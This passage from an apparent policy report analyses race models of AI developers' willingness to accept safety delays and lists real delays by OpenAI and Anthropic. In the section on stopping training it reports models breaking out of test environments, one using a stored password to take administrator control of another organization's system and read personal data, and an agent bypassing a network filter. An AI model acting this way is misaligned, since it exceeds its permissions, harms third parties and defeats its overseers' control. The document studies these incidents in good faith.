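The leader can therefore accept a penalty of up to its lead divided by the hostility, e, without tempting the follower to overtake. A leader two months ahead can spend two months on safety if e is 1 and four months if e is 0.5. It can spend more than its lead when e is 0.5 because the follower would rather lose to a careful rival than win with an unsafe system.

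Under this rule, if the teams are level (L is zero) and there is any hostility between them, neither can accept a penalty for safety without giving the other a reason to accept a slightly smaller one. If OpenAI and Anthropic had been bitter enemies, the rule would have let OpenAI accept a penalty equal to its lead in September, which was under two months. Nobody has a way to measure e for real companies, though, and the rule assumes that each team knows how strong the other is.

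### When safety gets harder as systems improve

The two-team game treats safety as a fixed number of months. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let it become more expensive as AI systems improve. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × (compute for performance)^β

s = A × (compute for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B set how productive the compute is, and α and β set how quickly its benefits grow as more is added. The important parameter is θ, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax.

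If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its compute for performance must use four times as much compute for safety to keep the same odds of avoiding a disaster. If it only doubles both amounts, those odds fall by 29 percent. If compute becomes so expensive that the developer halves both amounts, its odds rise from 4 to 5.7, which means its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80 to 85 percent. If θ were 0.5, the same cut would lower that chance from 80 to 77 percent.

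In the full model, developers also change how they divide their compute when its price changes, but the threshold is the same. Between identical rivals, more expensive compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Jensen and colleagues found this rule by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, so they call it a robust observation rather than a theorem.

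Nobody knows whether θ is above 1 for protection against scheming. OpenAI found that stronger pretraining helps models reason without writing, which suggests that θ is positive for keeping reasoning legible. A developer that accepted the penalty for legible reasoning last year might therefore refuse it next year.

This model also differs from the two-team game in how a small lead affects safety. In the two-team game, even a short lead allows some safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen writes that safety tends to be high when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when rivals are evenly matched. It can be especially low when one developer is only slightly ahead, because the laggard may find it worth cutting corners to catch up. In the basic version of Jensen and colleagues' model, the laggard's system can also cause a disaster, whereas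 in the two-team game only the winner's can.

### The price of one more month

Neither model predicts how many months of delay a real company would accept. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closer because it examines when a developer will accept one more month of delay.

The model covers a takeoff period, during which AI goes from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer's system wipes out all three companies. If there is no catastrophe, all three keep their businesses and one also wins a commercial prize. The earlier a developer finishes, the more likely it is to win the prize.

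Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, which adds up month by month. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance. V is the hazard that would be removed if every developer delayed by one more month. With N equally dangerous developers, a one-month delay by a single developer removes only V/N.

That developer loses something in return. It receives its future income a month later, which reduces its value by the monthly discount rate, r. Its odds of winning the prize also fall, because each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. (The e in Gan's formulas is the base of natural logarithms, not the hostility of the two-team game.) The loss also depends on π, the prize's share of everything the industry will be worth at the end. For developers that are level, it comes to κ(N − 1)π/N. A developer accepts the month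 only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's hurdle:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In the baseline, N is 3, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. With this κ, a one-month head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about 8 percent, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. Nr is 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month.

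Under a common rule, all three developers slow down together, so nobody's odds of winning change and the industry counts the full reduction in hazard. It accepts another month of delay whenever V is at least r, which is 0.25 percent. This is 33 times lower than the threshold without the rule.

These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, so they need converting into probabilities. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, racing developers would accept a one-month delay by all three only if it lowered that chance by at least about two percentage points. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.06 percentage points would be enough.

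Gan also gives a formula for how much later a developer finishes if it does less research:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

T is the length of the takeoff period when the developer uses a share x of its compute for research. At full speed, the share x₀ is 50 percent and the period T₀ is 18 months. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. The growth rate γ is ln 2/12, so the research a fixed share can do doubles every year as the developer adds chips.

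If the developer halves its research share to 25 percent, the right-hand side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, and T is 22.1 months. The delay is only about four months because the developer reaches each later stage with more chips than it would have had at full speed. By the same formula, a safety method that used a tenth of the research compute would delay the developer by 0.6 months.

The table shows where developers stop slowing down in each case.

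| Case | Hazard cut needed to accept a month | Compute used for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing developers | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers, early arrival half as decisive | 4.5% | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
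| Three developers, no reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a developer raises the hurdle, since each one takes a smaller share of the danger into account and has one more rival to take the prize from. In those rows, the industry's total danger is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds its own danger instead, the contest part of the hurdle is highest with three developers, and each may do less research when a fourth joins. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

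The common rule looks unrealistic because it would almost completely halt research. Gan also tries a milder version that delays the end of takeoff by at most 12 months. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent and achieves about 40 percent of the benefit of the full 51-month delay.

In this model, making safety research more productive reduces risk less than it otherwise would, because racing developers respond by going faster. If developers learned 25 percent more from safety research each month and kept their research share at 50 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But racing developers would raise that share to 61 percent, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent. Reducing the safety tax is still worthwhile, but competition cancels about a quarter of the gain.

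### Assumed inputs

None of the main inputs is measured. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes the research share of 50 percent, the prize share and the discount rate. Gan describes the whole exercise as an illustrative scenario.

The 8.3 percent hurdle is also calibrated rather than predicted. Gan assumes that racing developers use half of their compute for research and calculates that, at that share, another month of delay would remove 8.3 percent. Discounting and the shared danger explain 0.75 percent of this, and the paper sets κ so that the contest accounts for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, the same procedure would give a hurdle of 1.7 percent. A critic can fairly say that the calculation only shows how strong the contest must be if developers race this hard.

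For some inputs the calibration has no solution. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a research share of 50 percent an equilibrium. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals used 50 percent would do better either by almost stopping or by racing at the maximum. Gan sets how quickly safety research helps by assuming a 40 percent chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause, and the calibration fails if that chance is above about 49 percent. It also fails if more than about 79 percent of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use rather than from training new ones.

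The failure at low levels of danger matters most for predicting what companies will do. When the full-speed chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, a month of delay removes less than 0.75 percent, the reduction needed to justify the delay even without competition. Developers would then exceed the assumed speed even if they gained nothing by arriving first. According to Gan, surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model should use a higher number. Still, a chief executive who believes the risk is 5 percent might refuse a long delay without considering rivals.

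Delay is also worthwhile only if it improves safety. In the baseline, a year of safety research reduces all later danger by almost two thirds. Without that learning, slowing down would only prolong people's exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule for all developers would not slow anyone. For a developer, the case for delay therefore depends critically on whether its safety researchers would use the extra months well.

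The model leaves out income from customers during takeoff. It also holds each developer's research share fixed throughout, though real companies can change theirs when a rival does.

### Holding back without a rule

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a constant speed g between zero and one. Once the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster becomes possible, which would end both firms' profits.

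A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The danger of racing ahead of the threshold is summed up in one number, the effective hazard λ. Three outcomes are possible:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace forever.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing is an equilibrium and so is pacing, where the firms advance only as fast as safety does.
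- If λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing by both firms is not.

The lower limit on the danger is the extra profit growth that two firms get when both race instead of both slowing down. If the danger is smaller than that, either firm would abandon a shared slowdown. The upper limit is the growth that a firm gives up by slowing while its rival keeps racing. If the danger is greater than that, slowing alone is worthwhile.

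In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between them. The leader is deciding whether to slow down until its rival catches up. If the rival will race forever, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less by slowing than by racing, so it races. If the rival will also slow down once the two are level, the leader does better by slowing.

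The leader in this example gives up either its whole lead or none of it, depending only on what it expects of the rival. The danger and the profits are the same in both cases. Predicting how large a capability penalty developers will accept therefore requires knowing what they believe about each other, which can't be learned from index scores or compute figures.

If safety is far behind the frontier, the leader races forever even in the pacing equilibrium, because during a long pause it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to danger. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain.

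The threat of a future race can keep the firms to a slowdown, but only if each can see what the other is doing. If firms hide new systems for a fixed time before deployment, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, when the hazard is capped, the slowdown lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for about four months in 2026, so a hidden period is a realistic assumption. But Fudenberg and Koh express time in abstract units, so we can't tell from their limit whether four months is too long.

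In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves more of it to speed and raises the risk. Gan reaches a similar result in a model where each developer keeps its own compute, so the finding doesn't depend on a fixed pool.

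When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Such a firm might refuse to slow down alone but sincerely support a rule that slowed everyone, which fits how some AI executives now talk.

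The same paper finds that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few, more resources can improve safety. In Jensen and colleagues' model, extra compute can also help or harm, depending instead on how quickly safety gets harder.

### People playing the race

The models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race for small amounts of money in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Their analysis covers 338 people recruited online, in 172 pairs, who took the role of companies competing for technological supremacy.

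In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

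Unsafe choices also carried a personal risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of unsafe choices times a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose safe would expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe would each expect 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. Mutual caution was clearly better at the two higher levels, but it was fragile because a single unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chose safe. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one choice carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback.

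From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had wrongly predicted that players would choose the safe option more often at 90 percent than at 60. They had also expected players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to affect their choices, but found no evidence that it did.

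The finding in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis and is weaker than it sounds. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result only just passed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices. In simpler versions, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, though that result did not pass the threshold.

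The rival's last move predicted behavior better. In the same full analysis, after a round in which the players had been level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when only the rival had chosen unsafe as when both had chosen safe. This somewhat supports Fudenberg and Koh's point that expectations about the rival can decide the outcome.

The experiment provides little evidence of how large a penalty a company would accept. The players risked only a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

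### Where the models agree, and why they give no figure

These models make very different assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence about the direction of the effects. In the models by Gan, by Fudenberg and Koh, and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, developers would under some conditions accept a longer delay together than any of them would alone. Adding rivals generally makes a race more dangerous. In the theoretical models, greater danger makes developers more willing to slow down, though the experiment suggests that people respond to it less than they should.

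The effect of a lead on safety is less certain. A longer lead increases safety in the two-team game, as does an overwhelming lead in Jensen and colleagues' model. A short lead may be worse for safety than no lead, because it gives the trailing developer a reason to take risks. Most recent leads among American developers have been short.

The models can't predict how many months of delay real companies will accept for safety, because the answer depends heavily on quantities that nobody has measured. The most important of these in Gan's model is κ, the advantage of arriving a month earlier. Halving κ lengthens takeoff from 18 to 29.4 months, an increase larger than the six-to-eight-month lead American developers have over Chinese ones.

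κ may be low because customers can switch suppliers easily and late entrants can copy pioneers, so a month's head start may win little in the long run. But if the leader's AI speeds up work on its next system, an early advantage in capability may grow and κ may be high. Gan does not estimate κ from market data, which would be hard because the prize in the model is leadership after a takeoff that has not yet happened.

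The theoretical models also treat each developer as a single decision-maker with one goal. A real company depends on investors, who may withhold money after a delay, and on employees, who may leave if it races recklessly. These pressures work in opposite directions, and a company may feel them long before anyone wins the race.

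## What delays and losses have developers accepted in practice?

The decisions of real companies show how many months of delay developers will accept, but race models do not. Between 2019 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back a model or stopped some of their training on safety grounds at least ten times. A company that keeps a finished model off the market loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model. A company that stops training also loses some progress.

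### Holding back finished models

OpenAI was the first to hold back a model over safety concerns, saying in February 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full. Tech Trenches mentions the decision because Amodei led the research team that built the model. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full one in November. The nine-month delay cost it little because it was not yet selling access to its models.

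Anthropic waited longer with its first Claude. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Claude went on sale only in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, which then topped Epoch AI's index for almost a year. By then Anthropic had lost whatever lead it had in 2022, and the race it had hoped not to speed up had already begun.

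The next delay was short. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered thorough tests anyway. After almost a week, the testers concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision "painful". A week is a small part of any lead described above, so his remark suggests that executives feel the pressure well before a delay is long enough to lose them their rank.

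Holding back Mythos was a far larger sacrifice. Anthropic had the model by February 2026, opened it to selected users in April and sold a version with added safeguards to the public in June. By the dates given earlier, Anthropic was perhaps two months ahead of OpenAI at the start, and Amodei thinks it gave up much of its lead. Tech Trenches adds that, despite the restriction, an unauthorized group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

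OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best product available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next generation, GPT-6.2, appeared. On that view, OpenAI gave up the release when it was already behind Anthropic.

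Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would also hold back new frontier models from general sale until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the hold had probably done the company little harm by early December.

### Less time for testing

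Testing before release is the most routine delay, and at OpenAI it became much shorter. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with newer models. OpenAI said in response that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

GPT-4 had no close rival, so OpenAI could spend six months testing it. Six months is longer than any lead OpenAI or Anthropic has recently had over the other. The cut in testing time since then fits the prediction that evenly matched rivals take less care, although better tools would have shortened the work anyway.

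### Stopping training

In 2026 developers also began to stop training, mostly after their models broke out of the environments meant to contain them. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four models reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. An error in work with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One early model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system and read someone's personal data.

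Anthropic suspended some of its security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that pause was several weeks long.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September and scored nearly two months ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, so the two weeks amounted to about a quarter of OpenAI's lead afterwards.

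The September pause was broader and is harder to measure. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

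The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also cites a model that bypassed its safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI set no end date but promised to resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Lotz, writing two months later, does not give the length of the September pause, so it can't be ranked by duration against other training stops.

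Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of a company accepting a delay that no accident forced on it. Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by then. He said that neither a security incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the decision.

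Anthropic's explanation had changed since October, though. In the prospectus, it said the delay was meant to protect the model's parameters and other intellectual property from theft, and in November Amodei added better alignment as a reason. The parameters are among a developer's most valuable property, so Anthropic might have accepted part of this delay for ordinary business reasons.

The delay also took people away from capabilities work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its core capabilities teams to alignment and security, and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Those employees are about 2 percent of the company's staff of roughly 5,300, but surely a larger share of its researchers. If they stay in their new jobs, the loss will continue after pretraining starts.

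### Ten delays compared

| When | Developer and model | What it held back | Trigger | Length | Size against the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb to Nov 2019 | OpenAI, GPT-2 | full release | fear of misuse | 9 months | no lead in sales to lose |
| Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic, first Claude | release | wish not to speed up AI progress | about a year | all of any lead |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | release | staff warning about biological weapons | under a week | a small part |
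| Feb to June 2026 | Anthropic, Mythos | general release | fear of misuse | 4 months | about twice the lead over OpenAI |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic, several models | some security tests, riskier training tasks | models entered outside systems | several weeks | unknown |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI, latest models | reinforcement learning before release | attack on Hugging Face | 2 weeks | about a quarter of its September lead |
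| From Sept 2026 | OpenAI, most capable models | training, tests and use with tools | agent got round internet limits | no end date given | unknown |
| Oct 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | planned release | failure in internal tests | no end date given | Anthropic perhaps already ahead |
| Nov 2026 to Jan 2027 | Anthropic, next frontier model | pretraining | no incident, by its own account | at least 6 weeks | about a typical stay in first place |
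| From Nov 2026 | Anthropic, new frontier models | general release | weak detection of misuse | no end date given | unknown |

The table excludes OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 because it was part of the normal release process, and the company's later cut to testing because it reduced delay.

Four of the ten delays are about six weeks or shorter, if Anthropic starts pretraining in January. Three lasted from four months to about a year, and each time the developer already had a finished model it could use internally. Another three have no stated end. No company is known to have stopped a training run for longer than six weeks, except possibly OpenAI in its September pause.

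Three delays to training or testing followed incidents in which a company's own models had escaped their limits. An accident at a rival also contributed to Anthropic's pretraining delay. Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

Seven of the ten delays began in 2026, when leads among American developers were short. That would be surprising if developers simply did more for safety when their leads were longer. Greater danger explains the timing better, and Amodei gives a related explanation in the September essay. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn hardly anything about deception or loss of control from the models of the time, so nobody knew what to do with the extra time.

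Amodei calls the six-week delay substantial because leads in this industry are short. He estimates that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese developers, and close to the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays on top. Such a delay can lower a company's rank, but Lifland estimates that this one will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

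### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe the same choices to potential investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed on 26 October. False statements in such a document carry legal risk. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company warned that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar limits. NDTV reports that it also warned of delayed revenue and of falling behind its rivals if it paused training.

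These warnings accurately describe the direction of the loss but don't show its size. Lawyers use the risk section of a prospectus to list anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's was about 94 pages long.

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter it described came from models less than six months old. Revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent above the second, so new models brought in roughly $9 billion to $13 billion in three months, depending on which of the two quarters the 80 percent figure covers. A long hold on releases would put that income at risk almost at once. A delay to pretraining would reduce it only later, when the next model was released behind schedule. Anthropic said in an earlier draft of its prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2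 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Zvi reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work inside the company) on its own, but will carry out the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry joins. He also finds that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that improves itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Yet Anthropic disclosed in the same filing that it had chosen, alone, to delay pretraining by more than a month.

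The two positions are compatible if Anthropic distinguishes a one-off delay from a slower pace. Amodei made a similar distinction in his September essay, committing Anthropic to evaluators straight away but leaving limits on the rate of progress to agreements between companies and governments. He argued that developers could slow down together without losing commercial advantage or the American lead.

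Anthropic could also afford the wait. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and according to Zvi it was already profitable by the measures he considers most important. A smaller developer that needed its next model to raise money might not have survived the same delay, or might not have tried it.

### The share price on the day

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, to close at $106.45, according to WPXI. They had been trading for eleven days. The week before, they had dipped below the $83 offering price, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

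The rise in Anthropic's shares is weak evidence that investors reward restraint. They had known since the October filing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, so the essay's news was mainly the length of the delay and Amodei's proposals for legislation. Tech Trenches points out that index funds also contributed to the rise. They had to buy shares because the index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. The shares were up about 8 percent in early trading, soon after the essay came out, and gained about as much again by the close.

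The offering itself is better evidence. Investors bought $81 billion of shares after Anthropic told them about the delay and the risk of falling behind. They were willing to fund a company that had accepted a delay, though this does not show that they liked it.

In the November essay, Amodei argues that restraint also helps recruitment. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Other companies then take more interest in it. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is right, the net penalty is smaller than the lost sales alone. However, he gives no figures, and he says that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its lead at many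 points.

### Rivals that kept releasing

Other developers kept going while OpenAI and Anthropic held back. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

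Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, on 10 August, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. But he also said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Without dates, that delay can't be compared with the ten in the table.

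Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that held back, did not coordinate their delays. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the OpenAI incident of 20 September and ten days after Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for limits on how far AI should surpass people, but Tech Trenches notes that it contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Lotz reports that both companies acknowledge a competitive loss from slowing down. Neither has shown that a rival slowed down in response.

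### Can outsiders check a delay?

Outsiders can confirm a withheld release fairly easily, because customers can see that the model is not on sale and outside testers sometimes get early access to it. They have no such evidence for a postponed training run. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough.

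Its author still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false claim in the prospectus would carry legal risk. That seems right, but the original date may have been optimistic. Large projects slip for many reasons, and a company could present part of an ordinary delay as caution without stating anything false.

In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access, the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. According to Zvi, developers have since let evaluators in without giving them all the access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement expensive and annoying. METR's review of Anthropic ended on 29 October, before the weeks in which the postponed training would have started. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare its training schedule with its earlier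 plans if the company gave them the records.

Critics also question the motive. Tech Trenches lists a series of Anthropic warnings issued around the time of a product launch or financing event, though its author concedes that he cannot prove anyone timed them. The length of a delay matters more here than the motive. A six-week delay is still a delay if the company gains publicity from it, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a six-month delay without publicity.

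### No lasting loss from a safer training method

No developer in the ten cases adopted a training method that left its models permanently weaker, but some commercial and research losses do last. Zvi lists Fable's data retention rules among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter, when growth fell to 45 percent from 145 percent in the second. He also blames several unpopular models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, so it is unknown how much of the slowdown these safeguards caused.

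Safety research also takes resources. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. If the company had spent that share on capabilities instead, and it counted like any other training compute, the company would have gained about eight days by the formula for effective compute. Even a share several times larger would cause less delay than the pretraining delay.

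Companies rarely announce the training methods they decide against, so a developer may have accepted a larger loss without saying so. The nearest public example is OpenAI's rule against grading its models' reasoning. OpenAI has not disclosed how much capability, if any, it has lost by following the rule.

The stakes are higher with looped designs, and OpenAI limited its use of looping in Astra but did not abandon it. According to the earlier research figures, avoiding it entirely would have set OpenAI back by more than its September lead over Anthropic.

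## What do developers' written policies say they will do if rivals do not hold back?

Some developers publish safety policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add when a model has them. Several include a competitor clause, which makes a promise depend on what rivals do. Such a clause roughly indicates when the developer may stop accepting a capability penalty for safety.

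### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's main promise used to have no condition about rivals. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Read literally, that promise required Anthropic to pause for as long as the safeguards took, even if every rival overtook it.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise. According to Firstpost, Anthropic said the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In the version that took effect on 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It concedes that this has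 not happened yet.

The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the second list alone. An appendix then adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
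- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. It does so if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and the trend points to further acceleration. Anthropic's example of a doubled pace is effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of 9-fold. METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the company is close to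 this threshold. But Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress it made without much help from AI, which may be stricter than METR's baseline.

The policy gives no number of months for a "significant" lead. Suppose Anthropic is L months ahead and the smallest lead it considers significant is S months. If its rivals carry on at full speed, each month of delay uses up a month of lead, so the longest delay the first commitment can require is

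d = L − S

With a two-month lead and a one-month minimum, Anthropic would have to delay by no more than one month. That is less than the two-team race game allows, where a leader could use its whole lead, or more, for safety without tempting the follower to overtake. The commitment might not even apply, because recent leads among the top American developers have been three months or less, and a rival three months behind will arguably have such a model "soon".

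A rival that is both close and careless releases Anthropic from both commitments that require delay, the first because the rival is close and the second because it is careless. If "soon" could mean eight months, a single Chinese developer with weak safeguards could release Anthropic from both.

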